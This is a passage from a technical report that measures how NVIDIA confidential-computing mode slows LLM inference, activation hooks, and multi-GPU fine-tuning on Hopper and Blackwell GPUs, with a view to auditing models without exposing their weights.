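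CC mode also raised the average time to the first token by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen, but requests spent most of that time in a queue. Mistral's average wait was already about 280 seconds with CC mode off. The reported speeds imply answers of about 1,000 tokens, so the GPU completed about 1.5 requests per second while 10 per second arrived.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress. With 100 requests, Mistral completed 1.54 per second in normal mode and 1.32 in CC mode. Qwen reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second at 32 simultaneous requests in CC mode, while in normal mode its throughput kept rising until it reached 1.01 at 40.

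Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may need more spare capacity in CC mode. However, Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than Mistral's 7 billion. The result could therefore also mean that CC mode slows inference more when the GPU has less arithmetic to do. Verma and Drean found this pattern on an H200, where Llama 3.1 8B lost 8% of its throughput and Llama 3.3 70B lost 1%. Wang and colleagues do not name their serving software and did not profile the GPU, so we cannot tell how much of their loss a patch would remove.

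*Confidential LLM Inference*, by a team at ETH Zurich, found a smaller loss on H100s, 4 to 8% of throughput, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. Most of the study covers running models on CPUs alone, which avoids the encrypted path. The team ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on Intel servers and compared confidential runs with runs directly on the same hardware.

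On a single processor, a confidential VM with TDX lost 5.5 to 10.7% of throughput. An ordinary VM lost 1.8 to 5.4%, so part of the TDX loss comes from virtualisation itself. SGX, an older Intel feature that protects a single program instead of a whole VM, lost 4.8 to 6.2%.

On two processors, the loss with TDX rose to 12–24%. The processors have to encrypt the traffic between them, and the TDX software did not reliably keep data in the memory nearest the processor using it. The 70-billion-parameter model did not fit in one processor's memory, and on two processors it took more than 200 milliseconds per token, slower than most people read. A processor-only enclave may be good enough for experiments on small models, but a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would probably be too slow for most research.

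### Why hooks force eager mode

The UK AI Security Institute's library vllm-lens lets researchers read and change activations while vLLM runs a model. A researcher adds an option to an ordinary request to get activations back or supply a steering vector, and the library then attaches hooks to the model's layers. Since vLLM processes tokens from several requests in the same pass, each hook has to find the tokens that belong to a given request and act only on those. According to the library's announcement, *vLLM-Lens* (2026), vllm-lens then moves the recorded activations to CPU memory, compresses them, and holds them until the answer is complete.

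vllm-lens has to run vLLM in eager mode because its hooks are Python functions that run on the CPU, and a replayed CUDA graph would skip them.

The vLLM option for this, enforce-eager, turns off both graphs and torch.compile, a PyTorch feature that can merge small operations into fewer, larger ones, according to vLLM's documentation. The processor then has to submit each operation separately and may have more of them to submit. A different option turns off only the graphs, but the compiled code might skip a hook that the library attaches later. The example that vLLM (2026) gives for Glassbox, another tool for inspecting models, also uses enforce-eager.

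Asad and Grunseid tested Qwen3.5-9B in eager mode on a B200. CC mode cut throughput from 246 to 127 tokens per second, so each pass took 94% longer, compared with 50% longer when vLLM used graphs. CC mode added about 30 milliseconds per pass in eager mode. At 12 to 20 microseconds per submission, that is roughly 1,500 to 2,500 submissions, around ten times as many as in their stripped-down timing model.

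Verma and Drean also found that eager mode added 25 to 35 percentage points to vLLM's decode overhead. Yin and Wang's tests are the exception, since eager mode slowed inference equally with confidential computing on and off.

Eager mode is slow on an ordinary GPU too. In the Qwen3.5-9B test with CC mode off, vLLM produced 1,772 tokens per second with graphs and 246 without them. But in its developers' own test, vllm-lens was only about 20% slower than plain vLLM when generating 1,000 answers with OPT-30B and recording one layer. The difference is probably due to batch size. The vllm-lens test could process many answers together, so the GPU did more arithmetic per submission, while Asad and Grunseid ran only eight requests at a time on a smaller model.

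*vLLM-Lens* reports that, on the same task, the library was 8 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used model library, and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular interpretability tool. Teams that use those tools also normally run in eager mode and start from a much lower speed.

### Hooks on eight H200s

Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, measured the effect of hooks in CC mode on a frontier-scale model, using vllm-lens with GLM-5.1 (about 744 billion parameters) on eight H200s. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) published the timings in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Both work for Tinfoil, which supplied the confidential platform for the test.

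With CUDA graphs and no hooks, CC mode added 6.7% to GLM-5.1's running time. With vllm-lens attached, it added 33.4%. The post's text gives the overhead for GLM-5.1 as "33-38%", but the upper figure belongs to a second model that the post does not name. The timings in seconds are for that model as well:

| Setup | CC mode off | CC mode on | Added time | Added time, GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
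| CUDA graphs, no hooks | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Eager mode, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
| Eager mode with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Eager mode alone accounts for about 87% of the time CC mode added to the run with vllm-lens. CC mode added 0.601 seconds to that run and 0.525 seconds to the eager run without hooks. The hook code may account for less than the remaining 13%, since the run with hooks was slightly faster than the run without them when CC mode was off. That difference is probably random variation. The post includes no eager run without hooks for GLM-5.1, so the breakdown for that model is an inference, although its other two figures follow the same pattern.

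The confidential run with hooks took almost five times as long as the run with graphs on ordinary hardware, at 2.168 seconds against 0.445. About two thirds of the extra time comes from running without graphs and would occur without CC mode too. A team that already uses vllm-lens on its own machines runs without graphs now, so it would notice only the 38% that CC mode adds. Planning from production serving speeds, however, could lead a team to underestimate its computing needs by a factor of almost five.

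It is hard to tell how well these results apply to other experiments because McCann-Sayles and Verma do not report how many requests ran at once, how long the answers were, how many layers the hooks recorded or how often they repeated the test. The overhead also depends on the hardware. Verma and Drean found that a kernel submission in CC mode took about 2.0 times as long on Hopper and 3.5 times as long on a B300. The same test on Blackwell could easily show a higher overhead, as the 94% on a B200 suggests.

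### Keeping graphs while reading activations

McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest leaving only the hooked layers in eager mode and running the others from graphs. They describe this as future work, and nobody appears to have published a test of it since. vLLM already breaks its graph at every attention layer, so the idea looks feasible.

The benefit would depend on how many layers the team wants to study. In the 36-layer timing model described earlier, an eager pass needs about 181 submissions. If the team steers the model at one middle layer, the processor would submit that layer's five operations separately and replay one graph before them and another after them, for a total of seven submissions. With 20 microseconds of added delay per submission, CC mode would add about 0.14 milliseconds per pass instead of 3.6. If the team records all 36 layers, almost nothing would be left to replay, and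 nearly the full delay would return.

Copying the activations can also cause delays. If every hook copied its activations to the CPU immediately, 36 small copies at 30 to 40 microseconds each would take more than a millisecond per pass. Collecting the activations in GPU memory and copying them together would avoid most of this delay.

A newer tool called DMI (Deep Model Inspector) collects activations while keeping CUDA graphs for every layer. CUDA can record DMI's hooks as part of the graph, so they run at each replay. The hooks put activations in a buffer in GPU memory, and a separate component sends them to the CPU in the background. DMI works with vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. The project's page, *Enable LLM Internal Observability*, reports an overhead of 0.4 to 6.8% for offline batches and about 6% for a moderately busy service.

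Those percentages are the overhead of DMI itself, and its speed in CC mode has not yet been measured. The design looks suitable because it avoids eager mode. But the background copies would still have to use the encrypted path, which carries about 12 GB/s from the GPU per context, and they would need their own thread, as in the SGLang fix. If that path is too slow, users can let DMI export less data, which may be acceptable for monitoring but less so for an experiment that needs every activation.

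DMI also collects activations without changing them, so a team would have to add its own support for steering. A developer that offered a fixed set of measurements and interventions could build them into the graphs in advance. The Evaluation Instrumentation Interface proposed in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* might allow this, but it still needs to be implemented and tested.

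Some experiments can avoid most of the overhead with existing tools. To train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, a team often needs activations only for existing text. The model can then process a large batch of text in one prefill pass without generating anything. In eager mode, such a pass needs roughly as many submissions as a pass that produces a single token. If CC mode adds 20 microseconds to each of 2,500 submissions, the total delay is 50 milliseconds, or 2.5% of a two-second pass. Even that delay could disappear if the CPU submits operations faster than the GPU completes them.

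## Several GPUs in one server

The 400-billion-parameter model from the opening example does not fit on one GPU, so several GPUs share it and exchange intermediate results while it runs. These results travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, which in an eight-GPU server runs through switch chips called NVSwitches. This traffic doesn't pass through the processor, so it avoids the slow encrypted path to the VM, but CC mode affects it in other ways.

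The amount of traffic depends on how the software divides the model. Tensor parallelism splits every layer, so each GPU computes only part of each result. The GPUs add up their parts in an operation called an all-reduce, normally twice per layer. If the activations for each token are 8,192 two-byte numbers, each token adds 16 KB to every all-reduce. Each all-reduce then handles about 131 KB in a decode pass for eight requests, and about 131 MB in prefill for an 8,000-token prompt. The delay per message therefore matters most in decode, and bandwidth matters most in prefill.

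In expert parallelism, each GPU holds some of a mixture-of-experts model's experts, the sub-networks from which the model picks a few for each token. The software sends each token's activation to the GPUs with the chosen experts and then collects the results. This pattern, called all-to-all, produces many small messages.

With data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different inputs. The copies exchange nothing during inference, but in training they must average their gradients at every step. A model too large for one GPU can still use data parallelism for some of its parts. For example, each GPU can keep a copy of the attention layers while the experts are divided among the server's GPUs.

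### From one GPU to a whole server

NVIDIA has three arrangements for confidential GPUs:

| Mode | GPUs per confidential VM | Traffic between GPUs | Software support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-GPU CC mode | 1 | None | B200 in driver 580, August 2025 |
| Protected PCIe (Hopper) | 8 | Unencrypted NVLink | Driver 570 or later |
| Multi-GPU CC mode (Blackwell) | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | Encrypted NVLink | Users report it working with driver 590 |

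In single-GPU CC mode, a server can host several confidential VMs with one GPU each, but these GPUs cannot work together on one model. NVIDIA (2025) lists this as the only supported mode for the B200 in its release notes for driver 580 and calls the limit temporary. A team using that release could not have run the 400-billion-parameter model confidentially on B200s, even in FP8.

Protected PCIe gives one confidential VM all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches of a Hopper server. CC mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but NVLink traffic is unencrypted, since no other tenant shares the switches. The earlier test of hooks on eight H200s must have used Protected PCIe, because Hopper has no other confidential mode for several GPUs.

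The mode works only on air-cooled eight-GPU servers, so a team whose model fits on four GPUs still has to rent eight. NVIDIA supports only its own communication library, NCCL, and rules out CUDA's interprocess communication, which lets separate programs share GPU memory. Research code with custom communication routines may need changes. The software cannot replace its encryption keys during a session. If a very long job uses up the message counters for transfers to the processor, the application crashes and the team has to restart the VM to get new keys.

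Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware, so tenants can share the switches. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described confidential VMs with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but one GPU was still the limit in that month's release notes. In an NVIDIA forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs. NVIDIA replied that a later release would support it, and a user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver 590. The Blackwell measurements below are from 2026 and use versions of driver 595.

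On an eight-GPU B300 server, Yin and Wang found 15 possible partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two, and eight with one. Activating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds. They ran two confidential VMs side by side with two GPUs each, and only those two GPUs were visible inside each VM. They also started a four-GPU VM but did not run CUDA programs on it. A software bug on the host prevented their eight-GPU test, but other teams have since run models on all eight GPUs.

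The fixed partition sizes can make a team rent more GPUs than its model needs. The 400-billion-parameter model needs three B200s in FP8 but would take a partition of four. In BF16 it needs five but would take all eight. The spare memory is still useful for the KV cache and recorded activations. On B300s, which have 267 GiB each, two GPUs would hold the FP8 weights and a partition of four would hold the BF16 weights, so two teams could study the model on the same server at the same time.

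### Who controls the switches

Software on the host sets up the partitions before a confidential VM starts. The main program is NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, which writes the routing tables that the NVSwitches use to direct traffic. With a single GPU, the developer can check the protected environment through attestation without trusting any such program.

When a confidential VM uses several Blackwell GPUs, attestation covers the VM and each GPU. The VM can also check that its NVLink connections are healthy and lead to the expected GPUs. But according to Yin and Wang, attestation does not yet cover the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the routing tables, so the VM has to trust the host for these.

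Encryption still hides the traffic's contents from the switches, so a wrong routing table would more likely break the connection than expose weights. But a developer that requires attestation for every component would have to make an exception here. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a separate VM that can be attested, and signing the routing state.

Hopper's security depends more heavily on its switches because they carry unencrypted data. So under Protected PCIe, according to NVIDIA's announcement, attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

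### How much slower NVLink becomes

Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s in the same confidential VM, about 45 times the rate at which one context could send data from the VM to a GPU. Research code should therefore keep data on the GPUs wherever possible. When Yin and Wang disabled NVLink, NCCL fell back to an ordinary network route at about 10 MB/s. A team whose multi-GPU job seems to have stopped should first check whether NCCL is using that route.

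Yin and Wang did not repeat the test with CC mode off. Asad and Grunseid did make that comparison, on four B200s:

| Test | CC mode off | CC mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy engines, read | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | 12% less |
| Copy engines, write | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | 11% less |
| Compute cores, read | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | 18% less |
| Compute cores, write | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | 18% less |
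| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% less |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% less |
| Short write, median delay | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The first four rows are probably totals over all twelve sender-receiver pairs, since one B200 can send at most 900 GB/s over NVLink. If so, copy-engine reads in CC mode would be around 670 GB/s per pair. Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for the all-reduce and all-to-all tests, but their raw figures give 16% and 13%.

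The longer delay for short writes may be more serious than the lower bandwidth. Verma and Drean found a similar delay on B300s, where CC mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each exchange of up to 1 MB. A model with 80 layers and two all-reduces per layer would then take an extra 1.6 to 2.4 milliseconds per decode pass.

Encryption does not seem to cause this delay. Verma and Drean measured 9 to 13 microseconds on H200s as well, and these are Hopper GPUs, which leave NVLink traffic unencrypted. They attribute the delay to bookkeeping in the GPU's firmware, which software could not easily avoid, but they cannot inspect the firmware to confirm this.

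Alternatively, much of the delay may come from launching the exchange. CC mode adds about 12 microseconds to a kernel submission on a single B200, which is close to the added delay per exchange. If this is the cause, recording the exchanges in a CUDA graph should remove most of it. A result from Asad and Grunseid is consistent with this. They split a model over eight B200s, used CUDA graphs and sent one request at a time. Each token took about 5.8 milliseconds with CC mode off and slightly less with it on. If each exchange had still added 10 microseconds, the 120 exchanges in a 60-layer model would have made every token about 20% slower.

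### Losing multicast

NVSwitches can normally do part of an all-reduce themselves. Each GPU sends its numbers to the switch, which adds them up and sends the total to every GPU. This saves bandwidth and leaves the GPUs' compute cores free for other work. Programs use this ability through a CUDA feature called multicast.

On Blackwell, CC mode turns multicast off. Verma and Drean explain that the switches are outside the protected environment and receive only encrypted numbers, which they cannot add. The GPUs have to exchange data and do the additions themselves. This mostly affects tensor parallelism, because expert parallelism sends different data to each GPU and has little for a switch to add.

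Some GPU programs use multicast for only a small part of their work but fail without it. One example is a kernel that combines an all-reduce with the normalisation step after it. In CC mode, serving software would fall back to separate, slower kernels. NVIDIA's patch for SGLang avoids this by giving the combined kernel ordinary shared GPU memory instead. A research team that writes its own multi-GPU kernels would have to make similar changes.

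Verma and Drean think the loss of multicast partly explains why Blackwell has higher multi-GPU overhead than Hopper, where the switches are inside the protected environment. However, NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the multicast functions as unsupported in Protected PCIe too. A later driver may have added support, or NCCL may use multicast in some other way. Without a test that turns off multicast alone, it is hard to say how much of the difference multicast explains.

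### Inference on a split model

Asad and Grunseid ran their most careful multi-GPU test with MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters per token. They served it on B200s with the patched version of SGLang, sending 32 requests at a time with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. They ran each setup five times and compared the medians. The throughput loss was 3.6% and 2.8% in two sessions on eight GPUs, and 1.5% on four GPUs.

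The four GPUs also produced 94 to 97% as many tokens as the eight, depending on which runs are compared. Two four-GPU copies of the model would therefore produce nearly twice as many tokens as one copy spread over eight. The weights use about four bits each, so they would take up roughly 130 GB and fit on a single B200. The test shows the overhead of tensor parallelism when a team uses more GPUs than it needs, but it is weaker evidence about models that have to be split.

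Shorter answers increased the loss. The table shows the results on eight GPUs, with the time to complete 32 requests calculated from the throughput:

| Answer length | Throughput, CC mode off | Throughput, CC mode on | Loss | Added time per 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1,701 tokens/s | 1,456 tokens/s | 14.4% | 0.81 s |
| 512 tokens | 2,301 tokens/s | 2,068 tokens/s | 10.1% | 0.80 s |
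| 1,024 tokens | 2,551 tokens/s | 2,372 tokens/s | 7.0% | 0.97 s |
| 2,048 tokens, single run | 2,531 tokens/s | 2,504 tokens/s | 1.1% | 0.28 s |
| 2,048 tokens, median of five | 2,586 tokens/s | 2,493 tokens/s | 3.6% | 0.95 s |

Single runs vary by about two percentage points, so the 1.1% figure is probably too low. Apart from that run, CC mode added between 0.8 and 1 second regardless of answer length. The overhead evidently comes from prefill, and longer answers spread it over more tokens. It is therefore proportionally larger in research that uses short answers, such as multiple-choice tests, or that runs only prefill to collect activations.

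Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to encryption of the large all-reduces during prefill, but these seem too small to explain all of it. Even in a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation, the all-reduces for the 32 prompts (32,768 tokens) would process about 86 GB. At the measured rates of 185 GB/s without CC mode and 156 GB/s with it, CC mode would add around 0.1 seconds. The loss for 256-token answers was also about the same on four GPUs (15%) as on eight, although fewer GPUs exchange less encrypted data. Slow kernel submissions during prefill may account for some of the remaining delay, in which case better software could reduce it.

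### Long prompts, with and without tensor parallelism

Asad and Grunseid also varied the prompt length, with 32 simultaneous requests and 256-token answers. They ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, with tensor parallelism over pairs of GPUs for the attention layers. They ran Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs, with data parallelism for attention, expert parallelism for the rest, and no tensor parallelism.

| Prompt length | Throughput lost, MiniMax with tensor parallelism | Throughput lost, Qwen without it |
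|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

With tensor parallelism, longer prompts mean larger all-reduces in the attention layers. As prompts got longer, the time CC mode added per 32 requests grew from about 0.7 to 3.1 seconds. Without tensor parallelism, the added time stayed near 1 second while the prompts took much longer to process, so the percentage overhead fell.

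The two runs use different models and different numbers of GPUs, although Asad and Grunseid write that the runs differ only in how they divide the model. Qwen uses 17 billion parameters per token, almost three times as many as MiniMax, so its GPUs do more arithmetic between exchanges. This could explain some of the contrast.

Another of their runs also complicates the explanation, because MiniMax lost no measurable throughput with 32,000-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and tensor parallelism over all eight GPUs. With that run's 16 simultaneous requests, a delay in proportion to the 3.1 seconds would have been about 1.5 seconds, or 5% of the total. The run also used overlapped scheduling and CUDA graphs for prefill, both of which were off in the comparison above. Those settings may matter as much as the choice of parallelism.

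For a large mixture-of-experts model, data and expert parallelism still look like a sensible first choice for long documents, provided every GPU has enough memory for a copy of the attention layers. A dense model has no experts to distribute, so it would usually need tensor parallelism or a pipeline, in which each GPU holds a different group of layers. A pipeline exchanges much less data, and Asad and Grunseid expect it to lose almost no performance in CC mode, but they did not test one.

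### When the software is not tuned

Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, is closer to the models that outside researchers would want to study. Verma and Drean ran it on B300s with vLLM, without the patches for CC mode. They compared tensor parallelism over four and eight GPUs:

| Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost, four GPUs | Throughput lost, eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
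| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

CC mode increased the time per token by 118% for a single request on eight GPUs. Splitting the model over fewer GPUs helped at every load, especially with few requests. Verma and Drean therefore recommend running two copies of the model on four GPUs each, if the model fits on four.

These losses are much higher than the 1.0 to 7.5% that NVIDIA measured for Qwen3.5-397B on B300s with patched SGLang. The models differ, but the software probably explains most of the gap. NVIDIA's comparison may also understate the slowdown from losing multicast, because it ran the ordinary server without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which allows faster exchanges between GPUs and can use multicast. With that option, the ordinary server might have been faster and the confidential server's loss therefore larger.

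Using several Blackwell GPUs also makes each kernel submission slower. Asad and Grunseid measured 31 microseconds in an eight-GPU partition, about twice the time on a single B200. Verma and Drean likewise found that the overhead doubled from one GPU to two on Blackwell but stayed about the same on Hopper. They could not explain the increase, but they expect that NVIDIA can fix it.

This matters a lot for research with hooks, which usually runs in eager mode. If a pass needs 2,000 submissions per GPU, they would take about 62 milliseconds in an eight-GPU partition and 31 on a single GPU. The 33% increase in time for GLM-5.1 with hooks was measured on H200s, which do not have this problem, so it may not apply to eight B200s or B300s. Nobody appears to have published the same test on those GPUs.

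### Training and fine-tuning on eight GPUs

Asad and Grunseid trained two of their own models on eight B200s with Megatron, NVIDIA's library for training large models:

| Model and method | Step time, CC mode off | Step time, CC mode on | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41B dense, BF16, tensor parallelism | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41B dense, FP8, tensor parallelism | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| 43B mixture-of-experts, expert parallelism | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

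They attribute all of the added time to encrypted traffic between GPUs. At the measured rates, an all-reduce takes about 19% longer in CC mode. For this to make the whole step 13% longer, the GPUs would have to spend about 70% of the step waiting for all-reduces. That is possible with tensor parallelism over eight GPUs, but it would mean the training setup itself could be improved a lot.

The paper attributes the larger overhead in FP8 to faster arithmetic, which would shorten the step and so increase the share of it spent on communication. But the FP8 step was 4% longer than the BF16 step even with CC mode off. A more likely cause is the extra work of FP8 training, since the software has to track the range of the numbers, which may require additional small exchanges between GPUs. Either way, FP8 saved no time in this test, and BF16 was clearly the better choice in CC mode.

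Outside researchers are more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to train one from scratch. Verma and Drean tested full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. With Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s, full fine-tuning lost 18.0% of throughput and LoRA lost 32.3%. With Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s, the losses were 21.0% and 29.7%. Full fine-tuning therefore takes 22 to 27% longer, and LoRA takes 42 to 48% longer.

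LoRA has the higher percentage overhead because it does less arithmetic per step but still needs many of the same kernel submissions and exchanges. It may still finish sooner than full fine-tuning, and it needs much less memory. Encrypted NVLink traffic cannot be the only source of overhead in training, because the H200s also had overhead and did not encrypt their NVLink traffic.

An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found far larger slowdowns. Data-parallel training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long per step on average, and GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, took 41.6 times as long.

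Their paper assumes that the GPUs encrypt every message they send each other. Hopper's Protected PCIe does not do this, so the results don't apply to that mode as NVIDIA released it. Verma and Drean mention a single earlier study of multi-GPU Hopper systems, probably this one, and note that it used emulated drivers. Blackwell encrypts the traffic, but uses dedicated hardware that runs at close to the full speed of the link. The study is therefore a poor guide to either generation, though it shows why Blackwell needed that hardware.

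Lee and colleagues trace the slowdown to the number of messages. In their all-reduce, the GPUs form a ring, and each one passes pieces of the gradients to its neighbour. With *n* GPUs this takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, which is six for four GPUs and 14 for eight. At every step, each GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives.

PyTorch also divides the gradients into buckets so it can exchange some while still computing others. The default bucket size is about 25 MB. GPT-2-XL has 1.5 billion parameters, so at four bytes each, its gradients would fill about 240 buckets, and four GPUs would go through about 1,440 rounds of encryption per training step. With larger buckets, Lee and colleagues reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL from 41.6 times to 3.03 times.

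On Blackwell, the same 240 all-reduces would add at most about 4 milliseconds of fixed delay per training step, based on the 10 to 15 microseconds per all-reduce that Verma and Drean measured. Larger buckets would reduce this delay, and a team can set the bucket size with the PyTorch parameter bucket_cap_mb.

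## Models and training runs too large for one server

The published measurements of CC mode on several GPUs come from single servers with at most eight GPUs. Whether a research project needs more than one server depends mostly on memory. Eight H200s have about 1,128 GB. Eight B200s have about 1,464 GB that software can use, and eight B300s have about 2,290 GB, based on the 267 GiB per GPU that Yin and Wang observed. CC mode takes up almost none of this memory. Asad and Grunseid found that the driver sets aside a fixed 700 MB on a B200.

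### What fits on one server

GLM-5.1, the 744-billion-parameter model used in the hook test on eight H200s, needs about 744 GB for its weights in FP8 and 1,488 GB in BF16. The FP8 weights fit on any of the three servers and would leave about 384 GB on eight H200s for the KV cache and recorded activations.

The BF16 version fits comfortably only on B300s, with about 800 GB left. Eight B200s fall 24 GB short. That gap is smaller than the difference between counting memory in decimal and binary gigabytes, so the weights might still load, but they would leave little memory for running the model.

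Training needs far more memory than inference. With Adam, the most common optimiser, it takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for two running averages. A model with 744 billion parameters therefore needs about 11.9 TB, or at least six B300 servers, before counting activations. Full fine-tuning needs the same amount because it also updates every weight.

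LoRA avoids most of this. If the LoRA add-on had 1% as many parameters as the model, the BF16 weights and the add-on's training data would take up about 1.6 TB, which one B300 server could hold.

Leading developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so the second half of this table uses a hypothetical model with two trillion parameters:

| Job | Memory needed | H200 servers | B200 servers | B300 servers |
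|---|---|---|---|---|
| 744 billion parameters, FP8 weights | 744 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 744 billion parameters, BF16 weights | 1,488 GB | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 744 billion parameters, training with Adam | 11.9 TB | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 trillion parameters, FP8 weights | 2,000 GB | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 trillion parameters, BF16 weights | 4,000 GB | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 trillion parameters, training with Adam | 32 TB | 29 | 22 | 14 |

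These are the minimum numbers of eight-GPU servers. Training the larger model on 14 B300 servers would leave almost no memory for activations, so a real run would need more.

A team that only wants to prompt a model or read its activations can therefore use one B300 server for models of up to about two trillion parameters, if it accepts FP8. Full fine-tuning of either model needs several servers. A job that fits in one server's memory may still take too long to run there. According to StorageReview, Google Cloud's largest systems for training and inference scale to tens of thousands of GPUs.

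### The route between two servers

On ordinary machines, GPUs in different servers exchange data through RDMA (remote direct memory access). In NVIDIA's version, GPUDirect RDMA, the sending server's network card reads data directly from GPU memory and the receiving server's card writes it into the other GPU's memory, so the data never passes through either server's CPU.

CC mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA. The network card is outside the protected environment, so it cannot access the GPU's protected memory. Asad and Grunseid describe the remaining route as GPU to processor to processor to GPU. If the two confidential VMs also encrypt what they send over the network, a transfer goes like this:

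1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer, and the VM on that server decrypts it.
2. The VM encrypts the data again, with a key it shares with the VM on the other server, and the network card sends it.
3. The receiving VM decrypts the data, encrypts it with a key it shares with its own GPU, and places it in another bounce buffer.
4. The receiving GPU fetches the data and decrypts it.

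The VMs cannot forward the first GPU's ciphertext unchanged, because the second GPU has different keys. The network cards also cannot read a VM's private memory. Asad and Grunseid traced the VM's operating system and found that it has a bounce buffer for disk and network traffic, separate from the one NVIDIA's driver uses for the GPU. Data sent to another server probably passes through both buffers at each end.

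Nobody appears to have published an end-to-end measurement of a model running or training across several servers in CC mode. Asad and Grunseid left transfers between servers out of their tests, and the fine-tuning runs by Verma and Drean used eight GPUs. For now, a team can only estimate the slowdown from measurements on one server.

One CUDA context on a B300 moves 11 to 12 GB/s each way. AI servers often have a 400-gigabit network card for each GPU, and each card can carry 50 GB/s. Even if all four steps ran at the same time, a transfer through one context would reach less than a quarter of the card's speed. If the second GPU copy started only after the first had finished, the rate would be below 6 GB/s.

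### What the detour does to training and inference

Suppose a team fully fine-tunes the 744-billion-parameter model on six B300 servers and spreads the weights evenly over all 48 GPUs. In each forward pass, every server must fetch the five sixths of the weights it does not hold. In BF16 that is 1,240 GB per server, or 155 GB for each of its GPUs. The backward pass fetches the weights again, and the servers then exchange a similar amount of gradient data. Each GPU therefore receives about 465 GB per training step.

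| Transfer rate per GPU | Time for the exchange in one step |
|---|---|
| 50 GB/s, direct RDMA with CC mode off | 9 seconds |
| 34 GB/s, several contexts in CC mode | 14 seconds |
| 11.3 GB/s, one context in CC mode | 41 seconds |
| 10 MB/s, the network route NCCL used when Yin and Wang disabled NVLink | 13 hours |

The two middle rows are optimistic because they leave out network encryption and assume that all eight GPUs in a server can transfer at full speed at once, which would put a heavy load on the processors. The last row reflects a configuration problem rather than a hardware limit, but a team could easily run into it.

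Training software normally overlaps much of this exchange with computation by fetching the next layer's weights while the GPUs work on the current one. Because copies in CC mode block the thread that starts them, the software would need separate threads to keep this overlap. Larger batches should also help, since the GPUs then compute for longer between exchanges.

NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list key rotation, the replacement of encryption keys during a session, as unsupported on Blackwell when a VM has one GPU. Without key rotation, a very long run could use up its message counters, as with Protected PCIe on Hopper. Sending all traffic between servers over the encrypted path would use them up sooner. A team planning a multi-server run should check whether its driver now supports key rotation, and should save checkpoints often even if it does.

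Inference could work much better if the team splits the model into a pipeline. For example, two B200 servers could each hold half the layers of the 744-billion-parameter model in BF16, and only the activations at the boundary between them would cross the network. With activations of 8,192 numbers, as in the earlier example, a decode pass for eight requests would send about 131 KB. At the rates Asad and Grunseid measured for transfers of about this size, copying the data out of one GPU and into the other would take roughly 0.1 milliseconds in total. An 8,000-token prompt would send 131 MB, which would take about 23 milliseconds at the B300 rates for one context.

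Tensor parallelism across both servers would add about 16 milliseconds to every token, because an 80-layer model would need about 160 exchanges per pass at 0.1 milliseconds each. It is better to keep tensor parallelism inside each server and use the pipeline only between servers. Hooks should still work with this arrangement, since every layer runs entirely on one server.

Some commercial services also run prefill and decode on separate servers and send the KV cache from one to the other. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be harder to set up in CC mode, though they did not measure it. Research teams can usually avoid the problem by running both phases on the same GPUs.

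### TDISP and direct transfers

A standard called the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) could remove the bounce buffers. It lets a confidential VM bring a device, such as a GPU or a network card, into its protected environment. The VM checks the device's identity and configuration, and the device locks that configuration. The processor then allows the device to read and write the VM's private memory, while hardware encrypts the traffic between them. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

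If the GPU and the processor both supported TDISP, data could move between them without a bounce buffer, which should speed up model loading and the collection of activations. Direct transfers between servers would also require a network card that supports TDISP. Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA to become available inside the protected environment once both the GPU and the network card support TDISP.

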